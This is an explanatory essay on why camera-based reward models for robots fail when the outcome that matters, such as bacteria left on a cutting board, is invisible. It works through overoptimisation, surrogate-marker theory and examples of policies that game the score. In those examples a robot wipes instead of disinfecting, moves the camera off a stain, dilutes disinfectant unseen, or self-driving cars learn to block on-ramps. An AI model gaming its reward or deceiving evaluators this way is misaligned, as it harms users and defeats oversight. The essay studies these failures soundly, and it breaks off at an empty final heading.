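# Camera-based rewards when the outcome that matters is hidden

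## How a camera image becomes a reward

A reward is a numerical score for what an AI system has done, and reinforcement learning is a family of training methods that change the system's behaviour to increase that score. In robotics, the score increasingly comes from a trained model that receives camera images or video of the robot at work, along with a description of the task. These scores are easy to obtain and work for many tasks, but people often want things from a robot that a camera captures poorly or not at all.

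A kitchen robot might have to clean a wooden cutting board after someone has cut raw chicken on it. When it finishes, the camera shows a spotless board. The user wants the board free of bacteria, but the image would look the same whether the wood carried a few harmless cells or enough salmonella to make people ill.

The *state*, s, is everything about the world that bears on the task, seen or unseen, including where the sponge lies, how wet the wood is, and how many bacteria remain in the knife grooves. An *observation*, o, is what the sensors record of the state, here an image or a video. The *observation function*, O, maps the state to the observation, so o = O(s). When o is a video, s covers the whole attempt. Real cameras add noise, so the general theory treats the observation as a random draw whose probabilities depend on the state. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models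 for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023) simplifies this to a fixed mapping, which is enough for most purposes.

The *true reward*, R(s), is the value of what happened by the user's own standard. An *appearance-based reward*, r(o), uses only camera observations. A robot that trains on camera scores therefore trains on r(O(s)), while its user cares about R(s). The contaminated board and the safe one are *look-alike states*, which means that s and s′ differ but O(s) = O(s′). So r(O(s)) = r(O(s′)), no matter what formula or neural network computes r. The bacteria are a *hidden outcome*, a part of the state that matters to the user but that the observations do not determine.

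A camera-based reward can fail on this board in three ways, which need different remedies. The model may score the board as clean even though a beetroot stain is visible in the image, an error that a better model might avoid. Bacteria don't appear in the image, so the model has no evidence of them. The robot might also move the camera until the stain is outside the frame, which alters the evidence the model receives.

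A *policy* is the rule by which the robot chooses its actions. Running the policy produces a series of rewards, and the *return* is their sum, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected return. The robot makes some attempts, the reward function scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions that led to high scores more probable. The robot then tries again with the adjusted policy. Many robot developers give one reward for a whole attempt instead of one per step. Either way, the algorithm uses only r, so R affects the policy only to the extent that r tracks it.

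### Why developers want a score from images

The older way is to write a reward by hand for each task. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin et al., 2026) describes a typical reward for placing a bowl on a plate, which combines the distance to the target with a condition that the bowl rests on the plate with the gripper open. A program can compute this only if it has the bowl's position. A simulator supplies the position, but on a real table someone has to install instruments to measure it. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu et al., 2026) judges such rewards practical mainly in simulation or in specially equipped workspaces. Each new task also needs its own program and perhaps its own sensors. The other common source of rewards is a person who labels every attempt. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker et al., 2026) attributes much of the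 difficulty of using reinforcement learning on real robots to the reliance on handwritten rewards and human labels.

An image score replaces all this with a camera and a written description of the task. Rocamonde and colleagues used the description "a humanoid robot kneeling" to train a simulated humanoid to kneel, a task for which their simulator had no reward function.

The saving has a drawback. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) reviews roughly 150 ways of checking robot behaviour and finds that the cheaper, earlier and more frequent a verdict is, the less a high score tends to indicate about the task. The cutting board is an extreme case. A swab and a laboratory culture would come close to measuring what the user wants, but they take a day or more, and a robot in training may need thousands of verdicts.

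### What the models output

The simplest image score is a similarity. CLIP, a pair of neural networks that OpenAI trained on captioned pictures, turns an image and a sentence into two vectors of equal length. Its training pushes the vectors of a picture and its own caption to point the same way. Rocamonde and colleagues used the cosine of the angle between them as the reward, with l for the sentence that describes the task:

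r(o) = CLIP_image(o) · CLIP_text(l) / (‖CLIP_image(o)‖ ‖CLIP_text(l)‖)

Adding a second sentence for the neutral scene, "a humanoid robot", also improved the score. Projecting the image vector part of the way onto the line between the two sentences' vectors reduces the effect of features unrelated to kneeling. A picture of the finished task can replace the sentence describing it. The picture specifies physical details that words leave open, but someone has to produce it, and a change of viewpoint can make the comparison less reliable. For the cutting board, either version measures resemblance to a clean-looking board, and the captions used to train the model seldom record bacteria counts.

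Other models output a success verdict, which is either a yes or no or the probability of a yes. For example, one can ask a general vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text, whether the video shows the task completed, then use the probability of the word "true" as the verdict.

A progress estimate instead places the attempt on a scale, for example from 0 to 1. Lee and colleagues compared progress estimates with binary success labels on three simulated manipulation tasks. They trained the same vision-language model to predict a binary success label, a continuous progress value or a progress grade from 1 to 5, then trained robot policies on each type of prediction. Both kinds of progress score worked nearly as well as the simulator's own reward, and the learned binary label did markedly worse. They chose the five-step grade because people can assign it more consistently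 than a continuous number.

The fourth kind of output is a pairwise preference: which of two attempts carries out the instruction better? Developers often turn such judgments into a score u with the Bradley–Terry model, in which

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(u(B) − u(A))).

The values of u are then meaningful only as a ranking of attempts like those in the training data. Comparisons make failed attempts usable because people can't easily say whether a robot that dropped the sponge halfway had reached 0.3 or 0.5, but they can see that it did worse than one that finished.

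Recent systems combine these outputs. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives one vision-language model three of them: progress at each frame, success at each frame, and a preference between two videos. The model learned from more than a million recordings, many of them failures. The survey by Liang and colleagues sorts 114 reward models by what their output represents, and it has one more group, whose models estimate the time still needed or the reward still to come.

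### Elapsed time as a training target

A progress model needs labels, and few datasets record how far along a robot was at each moment. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, took the labels from the clock. They started from videos of successful demonstrations and gave frame t of a video with T frames the label t/T. The model receives the frames up to that point, o₁ to oₜ, and the instruction z. Training makes the following sum as small as possible:

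Σₜ [r(o₁…oₜ, z) − t/T]² + Σₜ [r(o′₁…o′ₜ, z)]²

In the second term o′ is a video of some other task, so the score there should be zero.

The videos show only successes, but a robot in training fails often, so the team created examples of failure by playing video backwards. They cut a video at a random frame i and attached the preceding frames in reverse order, with the labels (i−1)/T, (i−2)/T and so on. If a ten-frame video is cut at frame six and rewound three frames, the labels rise from 0.1 to 0.6 and then fall to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. A video of a gripper closing on a cup, played in reverse, looks like a gripper letting the cup go. The team also marked the position of the first frame only, because a network given every frame's position could predict t/T without using the images.

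Squared error is smallest when the network outputs the average label of all the training clips it cannot tell apart. For videos that match the instruction, the score therefore estimates how far into a successful demonstration such frames usually come. This lets a model learn the visible stages of a task, their order, and that visibly undoing a step should lower the score. With about an hour of practice on this score, a two-armed robot raised its average success rate over five tasks from 12 percent to 68 percent. A person also watched the robot and supplied a bonus whenever it succeeded, so the improvement did not come from the image score alone.

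The target also has gaps. Elapsed time is only a rough measure of progress. Zhang and colleagues point out in their survey that careful alignment can take many seconds and change little, while one quick movement can finish a subtask. Reversed video is also only a rough substitute for failure. A dropped object falls forwards in time, and a sponge that misses a strip of the board does not look like any demonstration played backwards. Better labels and recordings of real failures could reduce both problems, because the relevant evidence is in view.

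Every successful demonstration ends with the label 1, whether or not bacteria remain, because the labels depend only on the frame number. If half the demonstrators had left salmonella in the grooves, the labels would be the same, so even a million more videos labeled this way would not help the model detect bacteria. If every demonstrator sprayed disinfectant, spraying would become one of the cues that mark late frames, and a robot that skipped it might score lower. But a robot that sprayed water instead would get the same score, because the frames would look the same.

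Zhang and colleagues report a case similar to the cutting board example. In one successful demonstration, their robot picked up a sponge, handed it from one arm to the other and scrubbed a plate, but the score tracked its progress poorly. They suggest this was because the public part of their training data had no two-armed robots and the camera's view of the sponge was partly blocked. More data might fix the first problem, but the second needs a better camera position.

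### Selecting, filtering and training

How much a flawed score matters depends on what developers do with it. The lightest use is selection, in which the robot produces n attempts, or predicts the results of n possible actions, and the one with the highest score is chosen. In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) formulate both selection and training as maximising the same reward model. Selection chooses among a handful of candidates from a fixed policy, while training changes the policy's parameters.

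Selection among n candidates needs only their order. It can return only attempts that the unaltered policy produced, as Wahi (2026) notes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a study of flattery in language models, shows that selection multiplies an attempt's frequency by a factor proportional to Uⁿ⁻¹, where U is the fraction of the policy's attempts that it outscores. Barring ties, the full factor is nUⁿ⁻¹, so no attempt can become more than n times as common. Suppose that in one attempt out of a hundred the robot wets the board so that the stains fade, and that this always gets the top score. With n = 16, selection returns such an attempt about 15 percent of the time.

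In filtering, developers score a stock of recordings, keep the best ones and train a policy to imitate them. Keeping the top tenth can make a given behaviour at most ten times as common in the data. Errors in the score now affect the policy, but developers apply the score only once, to recordings that already exist.

Training against the score removes that protection, because each new policy produces new attempts to be scored. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the initial policy. Ideally, training would then end with a policy that multiplies each attempt's initial probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/β), where r is the attempt's score and β is the strength of the penalty. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to robots, concluding that an outcome becomes more frequent if it outscores competing attempts, whether or not it is what the user asked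 for. As β shrinks, behaviour that was too rare to appear in any practical number of samples can become routine.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this pressure in language models, using a large reward model in place of human judgment to give the true score. They tracked the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far optimisation had moved the distribution of outputs from the original model's. Picking the best of n samples gives a divergence of log n − (n−1)/n, which is about 5.9 for a thousand samples and only about 10 for sixty thousand. Under reinforcement learning without a penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. With both methods, the true score first rose and then fell as optimisation against the learned score continued.

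Distance does not fully measure the danger. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning had to move the policy further than selection did to produce the same benefit or harm, and Wahi shows that a small shift is enough to cause harm when the exploit is close to what the policy already does. Still, uses that put more optimisation pressure on a reward generally need a more faithful reward, and the survey by Liang and colleagues reaches the same conclusion for robots.

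More training data allows more optimization against a score, but the benefit grows slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove that with M pairwise comparisons as training data and a divergence budget K, the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K). Once K passes about log M, moving further from the initial policy adds risk and no benefit. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the maximum gain by only about 40 percent. The result also assumes that the comparisons reflect the true reward, even if noisily. When the true reward depends on bacteria, comparisons by people looking at pictures of two spotless boards don't meet that condition.

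## When images are enough to judge the outcome

A reward computed from images can equal the true reward R in every state if and only if states that look alike have the same true reward. States that look alike always get the same image-based reward, so if that reward equals R in every state, R must be the same for states that look alike. Conversely, if states that look alike always have the same true reward, each image o corresponds to a single value of R, and setting the image-based reward r(o) to that value makes it equal R in every state.

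Images can meet this condition, determination, while leaving most of the state unknown, as long as they reveal what the user values. A camera pointed at a kneeling humanoid doesn't record the torque in its knees, but that doesn't matter to a user who only wants it to kneel. "Every state" also covers only the states the robot could bring about. If a kitchen sterilises its boards overnight and the robot only has to remove beetroot stains, any board that looks clean will be clean. With a noisy camera, one state can produce several images, so determination requires equal reward for any two states that could produce the same image.

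When the images determine the outcome, the proof shows that a suitable r exists, though training may not find it. Otherwise, no suitable r exists. For example, if two boards look the same in the images but are worth 0 and 1, any image score is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them.

### Scores that are right on average

Training compares policies, so it can tolerate errors about single boards if they average out. Write E_π[R | o] for the average true reward among attempts that end in image o when the robot follows policy π. If a safe board is worth 1 and an unsafe one 0, this is the probability that a board with that appearance is safe. The expected true reward of the policy, J(π), is the average of these averages:

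J(π) = E_π[R] = E_π[ E_π[R | o] ]

The stable relation condition is that the inner average is the same function m(o) for every policy the system might adopt. Under this condition, J(π) = E_π[m(o)], so the image reward r = m gives every policy its true expected value and ranks them all correctly.

Suppose a robot picks apples for sweetness, which its camera can't detect, and seven in ten red apples are sweet. Picking an apple doesn't change its sweetness, so the figure stays at seven in ten however many red apples the robot picks. A score of 0.7 is wrong for each individual red apple, but a policy that picks more of them still deserves its higher score. This would no longer hold if the robot could make green apples look red or feel ripeness with its gripper. A robot that used touch to choose among the red apples might bring back nine sweet ones in ten, but the image score would still be 0.7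 per apple.

Medical statisticians have studied the same problem for decades, because trials often measure a blood marker in place of a disease that takes years to appear. The treatment corresponds to the robot's policy and the marker to the image. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) traces the usual condition for relying on the marker to Ross Prentice, who in 1989 required the outcome to be independent of the treatment once the marker is known. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) uses a weaker version that requires only the average outcome at each marker value to be the same with and without treatment. It also requires those marker values to occur in both groups, so that the averages can be compared.

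It is tempting to think that the relation must be stable if an action affects the outcome only by way of the appearance. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* has a counterexample. Let T be 1 if the robot rinses a board and 0 if it doesn't, and let U be how clean the board was beforehand, which nobody recorded. The final appearance is S = T + U and the final hygiene is Y = S + U. Rinsing changes hygiene only through S. But U = S − T, so

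E[Y | S, T] = 2S − T.

If a rinsed board and an unrinsed board look equally good, the rinsed one started out dirtier and is still less hygienic. A model fitted to unrinsed boards learns Y = 2S, so it predicts that rinsing will add 2 to hygiene, but rinsing adds only 1.

The error can also reverse the sign. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) describes the "surrogate paradox", in which a treatment improves the marker, a better marker goes with a better outcome, and the treatment nevertheless makes the outcome worse. A change of policy from π to π′ shows where the paradox comes from. With m_π(o) for E_π[R | o],

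J(π′) − J(π) = ( E_π′[m_π(o)] − E_π[m_π(o)] ) + E_π′[ m_π′(o) − m_π(o) ].

The term in large brackets is the improvement in a score fitted to the old policy's data. The remaining term is the change in what each image implies about the outcome. If boards of any given appearance are at least as safe under the new policy as under the old, the remaining term can't be negative, so the outcome improves whenever the score does. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* gives three conditions that together rule out the paradox, and one of them is of this kind.

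Monitoring the images may not reveal that their relation to the outcome has changed. In an example from *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent starts on the left 70 percent of the time and its camera shows the correct side. Later it starts on the right 70 percent of the time and the camera shows the wrong side. In both periods, the camera shows "left" 70 percent of the time. Detecting such a change requires measuring the outcome itself under more than one policy.

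### The cutting board in numbers

Suppose the kitchen robot can either wipe a board or disinfect it, and that both leave it looking clean. Wiping makes the board safe with probability 0.20 and costs 0.05 in time and materials. Disinfecting makes it safe with probability 0.95 and costs 0.25. The developers have a generous set of training data, with a laboratory result for every board, and in 90 percent of the recordings someone disinfected the board. The share of clean-looking boards that are safe is then

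0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.875.

An image model fitted to these data gives a clean look a score of 0.875, and training subtracts the cost of the robot's action.

| | Wiping | Disinfecting |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the board is safe | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Cost | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| True value | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Image reward, with a clean look worth 0.875 | 0.825 | 0.625 |
| Image reward after refitting, with a clean look worth 0.20 | 0.15 | −0.05 |

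Training on the image reward produces a robot that always wipes. The average reward rises from 0.645 in the original recordings to 0.825 because wiping carries a smaller penalty. The true value falls from 0.645 to 0.15 because the probability that a clean-looking board is safe drops by 0.675, which outweighs the 0.18 gain from the smaller penalty.

A larger image model would make no difference here. For a given image, r(o) is a fixed number, and the average squared distance between a varying quantity and a fixed number is the quantity's variance plus the squared distance from its mean. Averaging over images gives

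E[(R − r(o))²] = E[Var(R | o)] + E[(E[R | o] − r(o))²].

A better model can reduce the last term to zero by learning the conditional average, E[R | o], but it can't affect E[Var(R | o)], which depends only on the world, the camera and the policy that produced the data. On the original recordings, this minimum error is 0.875 × 0.125, or about 0.109, and the model that outputs 0.875 already reaches it. The same model would pass any test on further recordings of the same kind.

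The size of this floor is a poor predictor of how much harm training will do. In the apple orchard, the floor for red apples is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, about twice the floor for the boards, yet the image reward ranks the policies correctly. If the floor is zero, the images determine the outcome, but only for the behaviour in the data.

### Refitting to the new policy

Refitting the model to laboratory results from the boards the new robot cleans does not fix the problem. The robot wiped all of those boards, so the model now scores a clean look at 0.20. The image reward for wiping becomes 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15, which is correct. The reward for disinfecting becomes 0.20 − 0.25 = −0.05, when the true value is 0.70, so the robot keeps wiping. No other score for a clean look would help, because for any score v, v − 0.05 is larger than v − 0.25.

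*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the look-alike problem arises even though all the actions take equal effort. In a kitchen version, the robot can leave the board dirty, wipe it or disinfect it. Disinfecting is best, even though it very occasionally goes wrong and leaves the board visibly dirty. If the evaluator scores a clean look above a dirty one, wiping scores highest because it always makes the board look clean. If the evaluator scores a dirty look higher, the robot leaves the board dirty. No way of scoring the two images makes disinfecting the highest-scoring choice.

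Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, analysed refitting when predictions influence what they predict. They call a model performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own use generates, so refitting would return the same model. The model that scores a clean look at 0.20 is stable. Perdomo and colleagues show that a stable model need not have the lowest error. In their example, a coin's odds depend on a visible feature with strength μ and on the forecast with strength ε. Refitting settles on a forecast parameter of μ/(1 − ε), but μ/(1 − 2ε) would give the smallest error. They measure only the quality of the predictions. On the cutting board, the robot still does the wrong thing even though the refitted prediction is as accurate as an image score can be for the boards it cleans.

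Refitting doesn't always converge, either. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a case where the refitted model alternates between 0 and 1 forever, which can happen when a decision switches at a threshold.

Refitting is more likely to help when the reward model is too simple to match the true reward everywhere. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies language models and finds that a reward model fitted to the first policy's outputs stops being the best approximation as training changes those outputs. A sufficiently flexible model with enough data could avoid that error because, unlike the value of a clean-looking board, the true reward of each output doesn't depend on which policy produced it.

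### Knowing how the board came to look clean

An evaluator who knows the robot's policy does not have this problem. If she knows that the robot always disinfects, she scores a clean look at 0.95, and subtracting the cost gives 0.70. If she knows that it always wipes, she arrives at 0.15. Lang and colleagues prove in general that if an evaluator knows the policy and how the environment works, and updates her beliefs correctly, her average score is exactly J(π). The proof uses the identity J(π) = E_π[ E_π[R | o] ], which holds for any policy. The stable relation was needed only because r had to be one fixed function. This evaluator does not need it because she uses a different function for each policy.

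She could calculate the policy's expected value directly, without looking at the pictures. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, and it is hard to see how a developer could have the necessary knowledge while training a neural network whose behaviour changes with every update. Their results about evaluators without this knowledge belong with the discussion of human judgment.

Planning research has long relied on the same idea. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) describe agents that keep a *belief state* b, a probability for each possible state, and receive the expected reward Σ b(s)R(s, a) for taking action a. They note that the agent seems to earn reward merely for believing that things are going well. This works because the agent computes b from a correct model of its actions and sensors, so b matches how often each state occurs.

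Their corridor example shows how much the record of actions adds to what the agent sees. The corridor has four squares. The third is the goal, and the other three look the same. The agent starts on one of those three without knowing which, so it gives each a probability of one third. It then tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise sends it west, and it doesn't see the goal. The probabilities for the three squares, from west to east, become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After another attempt with the same result, they are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The view never changed, but the agent can now be fairly confident that it is at the eastern end.

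A robot's reward can also depend on history if o is a video of the whole attempt. Some tasks require this. In an environment from *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2025), an agent earns a reward for sitting on a sofa only if it has been to the toilet first, so a picture of it on the sofa isn't enough to tell whether it earned the reward.

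In the cutting board example, the video shows whether the robot picked up the disinfectant, so the image model can learn separate values for wiping (0.20) and disinfecting (0.95). Subtracting the costs gives the correct rewards, 0.15 and 0.70. On the original recordings, the lowest possible squared error falls from 0.109 to 0.059.

The remaining error comes from boards that got the same treatment but turned out differently. One disinfected board in twenty is still unsafe, and its video looks like those of the other nineteen. This does no harm as long as the figure stays at one in twenty. But suppose the robot can save money by diluting the disinfectant without the video showing it. Every board still scores 0.95, the cost goes down, and training favours dilution for the same reason that it earlier favoured wiping. Scoring from video therefore also depends on a stable relation, in this case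 between how a process looks and its result.

### When the reward omits something the user values

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a theorem about rewards that leave out some of what a user cares about. In its model, a state is a list of L attributes, and the user's utility U rises with each of them. A constraint C(s) ≤ 0 limits which states are possible. C also rises with every attribute, so at the limit, more of one attribute means less of another. The robot's reward rises with each of J attributes, where J is smaller than L, and doesn't depend on the others. The robot keeps changing the world until its reward approaches the highest achievable value.

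If this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could increase its reward by shifting resources from that attribute to a rewarded one, so the state would not be final. For the cutting board, the shared resource might be the minute the robot has for each board. A robot rewarded only for appearance could take any seconds that would kill bacteria without improving the board's look and spend them on stains instead.

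An omitted attribute can reach its minimum without disaster, and the main theorem gives the conditions under which disaster follows. For any utility level u, however low, optimisation eventually pushes utility to u or below, provided that at least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor. This holds for every choice of incomplete reward if and only if, for each u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u is compact. Roughly, compactness means that pushing any attribute far enough in either direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u. Diminishing returns can ensure this. It is sufficient that U and C are sums of separate terms for each attribute, that every attribute always uses at least some minimum amount of resources per unit, and that the utility gained per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows.

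Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. The user values advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being equally, but the reward includes only two of the four. Utility rises at first, levels off and then falls below its starting point, whichever two are chosen.

The theorem doesn't apply where improving the appearance also improves what the camera misses. If the only way to remove a stain is to scald the board, rewarding stain removal also leads to killing the bacteria. Damage is also more limited when the worst possible hidden outcome is less severe. A board can't become worse than thoroughly contaminated, which is much less serious than the worst that can result from a crack inside a load-bearing part.

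The result also changes if the robot can't affect the omitted attributes at all. Because those attributes keep their initial values, the user can choose a reward that equals U, and every gain in reward is then a gain in utility. This is difficult to guarantee for attributes that nobody can see, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge for unmentioned attributes in general. They also propose that the user keep revising the reward to cover whatever currently matters most. They prove that utility then rises if the robot changes the world slowly enough and wastes no resources. But in their model, the user sees the complete state before each revision, which for bacteria would require at least occasional laboratory tests.

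Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, reach a milder conclusion from weaker assumptions. In their model, a system divides a fixed budget of effort among several dimensions of quality, with diminishing returns in each, and the evaluation covers only some of them. The system puts weight λ on the evaluation and 1 − λ on the user's objective. Whenever λ is above zero, the system puts less effort into the unevaluated dimensions than the user would choose. Wang and Huang note that the underlying result comes from economics, where Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that employees shift effort away from tasks that are hard to measure.

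The distortion they describe as inevitable can be small. Suppose appearance and hygiene matter equally, the evaluation gives appearance its proper weight, and quality grows with the square root of effort. The user would want effort split evenly. With λ = 0.5, the system puts 80 percent of its effort into appearance, and total quality is only about 5 percent below the best possible. As λ approaches 1, hygiene gets almost no effort and the loss approaches 29 percent.

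### How far training can go

Developers can also stop before the reward is fully optimised. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a condition under which that is safe. They start from a base policy, such as the behaviour of the people who supplied the demonstrations, and assume only that the reward used in training correlates with the true reward under that policy. Write ρ for the correlation and σ for the standard deviation of each reward under the base policy. Then for any new policy that does only things the base policy sometimes does,

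(gain in R)/σ_R ≥ (1/ρ) × [ (gain in r)/σ_r − √((1 − ρ²) χ²) ].

Here χ² measures how much more often the new policy reaches particular states and actions than the base policy did. If the new policy always does something the base policy did one time in twenty, χ² is 20 − 1 = 19.

In the cutting board example, suppose the demonstrators left half of their boards visibly dirty, for a true reward of zero, and treated the rest as before. Half of all boards are then dirty, 45 percent are disinfected and 5 percent are wiped. The image reward's correlation with the true reward is fairly high, at about 0.79, but unconstrained training on it still leads to wiping every time. The average true reward falls from the demonstrators' 0.32 to 0.15.

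The formula guarantees a true gain of at least 0.12 for a policy of always disinfecting, where χ² is only about 1.2, but it gives no guarantee for always wiping. If training subtracts the penalty that Laidlaw and colleagues derive from their formula, the best policy leaves no boards dirty, disinfects about 85 percent of them and wipes the rest, for a true value of about 0.62. The penalty works here because the demonstrators usually disinfected. If they had usually wiped, it would have kept the robot wiping.

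In five simulated environments, Laidlaw and colleagues found that the training reward correlated with the true reward under the base policy. Optimising the training reward without a penalty still pushed the true reward below its starting level in all five. In one environment, self-driving cars were rewarded for the average speed of traffic and learned to block the motorway's on-ramps. Penalising changes in the states and actions that a policy reaches improved on the base policy in the four environments where they tested it. The fifth was a language model, for which this penalty is equivalent to the more common one on changes in individual actions. The action penalty gave no improvement in a simulation of insulin treatment, because slightly smaller doses at each step added up to very different blood sugar levels. Small changes could add up in the same way for a robot that wipes a little less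 thoroughly on every stroke.

### Four kinds of outcome

Whether a camera is enough depends on the outcome and on what the robot can do. If the outcome is visible, as with a bowl on a plate or a stain in the middle of the board, the images determine it. Any remaining errors come from misreading the images, and better data or a larger model can reduce them.

No model can find a stain on the underside of the board in pictures of the top, but the robot could turn the board over or the developers could add a camera. Either would supply a *decisive view*, an observation that shows whether the task condition holds. If o includes that view, the stain is an ordinary visible outcome. Similarly, the final picture of a disinfected board doesn't show that the board was treated, but an earlier frame would have shown the bottle.

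Other outcomes are only correlated with appearance, as an apple's sweetness is with its colour, or safety is with a video of disinfecting. An image reward can rank policies correctly in these cases as long as the correlation is stable. Developers need to know whether the robot can produce the right appearance without the outcome, and whether doing so would take less effort. They can test the correlation directly by measuring outcomes under two quite different policies that produce the same images. If the outcomes differ, the image score is safe only for behaviour close to that in its training data.

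An outcome may leave no trace in any image, from any angle or at any time. Suppose two bottles of disinfectant look identical but one has lost its strength. Even if the robot can tell them apart by smell, the camera reward gives it no reason to choose the good one, and it will choose the other if that is slightly more convenient. More video of the same kind won't change this, but a chemical test strip that changes colour in front of the camera would, because it makes the disinfectant's strength visible.

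## Force, contamination and hidden damage: how far looks and outcomes differ

A peach that a gripper has squeezed too hard, a cutting board with salmonella in its grooves and a cracked bearing can all look fine in a picture, for different reasons. The gripper's fingers cover the spot they squeeze, the squeeze lasts only a moment, and the bruise may take hours to darken. Bacteria are too small for a kitchen camera to resolve, and a thin film of them has no colour. The bearing's crack is beneath the surface of the metal. Each reason suggests a different way to detect the damage or contamination. Robot benchmarks and studies of hospital hygiene give some idea of how often a result that looks good is bad.

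### Force

Video of a moving object contains some information about force. By Newton's second law, the total force on an object equals its mass times its acceleration, so anyone who knows the mass and can track the motion can calculate the total. But the opposing forces in a squeeze cancel out in that total. If two fingers press on an egg from opposite sides, it stays still whether each presses with 1 newton or 10. The two grips could be told apart only by how much the shell bends, and an eggshell hardly bends before it breaks.

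*Visuo-Tactile World Models* (Higuera, Arnaud and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of different states that look alike. From a distance, a robot hand around a cup can look the same whether it is not quite touching the cup, brushing against it or holding it firmly. A hand resting on a cloth can look the same whether or not it presses hard enough to drag the cloth along. In these examples, the next few seconds of video show which state the hand was in, because the cup either rises or stays on the table. Later frames may not help if the user cares about the force itself, as with soft or fragile objects.

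*SoftVTBench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often robots squeeze soft objects too hard while otherwise doing what they were told. In the simulation, a robot arm with a two-fingered gripper picks up pastries and soft shapes such as cubes and cylinders, then puts them in a basket or on a plate. The simulator models each object as a mesh of small elements that stretch and compress, so the evaluator knows where every part of the object is at every moment. The policy instead gets two camera views, the arm's position, the gripper's width and a written instruction. One version also gets touch data from sensors on both fingers.

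To measure deformation, the evaluator subtracts the object's overall movement and rotation, then takes the root-mean-square displacement of the points in the mesh. The result, D(t), is a percentage of the diagonal of the box that encloses the object. To set a limit τ for each object, the team compressed it by increasing amounts beforehand, recorded the largest stable deformation and halved it. A run counts as a Goal Success if the object ends up in the right place and stays there briefly. The stricter measure is

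Safety Success = Goal Success, and no drop, and max D(t) ≤ τ.

Both versions of the policy learned by imitating demonstrations, starting from π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence that turns images and instructions into robot movements.

| Task | Policy's senses | Goal Success | Safety Success | Unsafe share of goal successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten different soft objects | Vision | 70.4% | 21.4% | 70% |
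| Ten different soft objects | Vision and touch | 71.8% | 35.6% | 50% |
| Choosing between two identical soft objects | Vision | 74.2% | 32.6% | 56% |
| Choosing between two identical soft objects | Vision and touch | 84.2% | 44.6% | 47% |

On the ten different objects, the two policies would earn almost the same reward for getting the pastry into the basket, since their Goal Success differs by 1.4 percentage points, but their Safety Success differs by 14.2 points. Touch reduced the median deformation from 10.7 to 8.7 percent of the object's diagonal, and the 95th percentile from 44.7 to 38.8 percent. On rigid objects, which have no deformation limit, touch had no consistent effect. Goal Success fell from 38.8 to 32.4 percent on one set of tasks and rose from 56.4 to 63.4 percent on another.

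Touch may not be the only reason for the safer runs. The policy with touch could set the gripper to any width, while the vision-only policy could only open or close it, and so couldn't hold a bun gently whatever information it had. Jing and colleagues chose this restriction because the range of safe widths came from their contact measurements, and would have given the vision-only policy information that its cameras couldn't supply. Separating the effect of touch from that of gripper control would require comparing the two policies with the same control. A dropped bun is easy to see, but the benchmark doesn't test whether a reward model watching the video could spot a flattened one.

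### When a camera can measure force

Cameras can do much better if something in view bends. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, gave a robot soft fingers and tracked their inner edges with an external camera that also measures depth. A soft finger works like a weak spring, so a small force produces a visible bend, while the same force on a steel finger might move it by less than a pixel. At each of N points along the fingers, their program measures the displacement dᵢ relative to the rigid base of the gripper. It then discards anything below a noise threshold τ and averages the rest:

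E = (1/N) Σᵢ max(‖dᵢ‖ − τ, 0)

Averaging helps because real contact bends neighbouring points together, while tracking errors tend to affect isolated points. The program converts E into a confidence between 0 and 1 that the fingers are touching something. Chen and colleagues report that a policy with this information outperformed both a vision-only policy and one with dedicated touch sensors at grasping objects of different sizes, unscrewing caps and writing calligraphy. It could also handle soft tofu. The method requires soft fingers that stay in view of the camera. The policy uses the amount of bending without converting it to newtons.

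Many touch sensors, including those in SoftVTBench and on the robot that Higuera and colleagues used, contain a small camera that films a soft pad as it deforms. Whether an image-based reward can reflect force therefore depends on whether some camera has a view of a part that bends measurably under the load. When a robot with rigid fingers holds an egg, an ordinary external camera has no such part in view.

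### Reaching the goal by unsafe means

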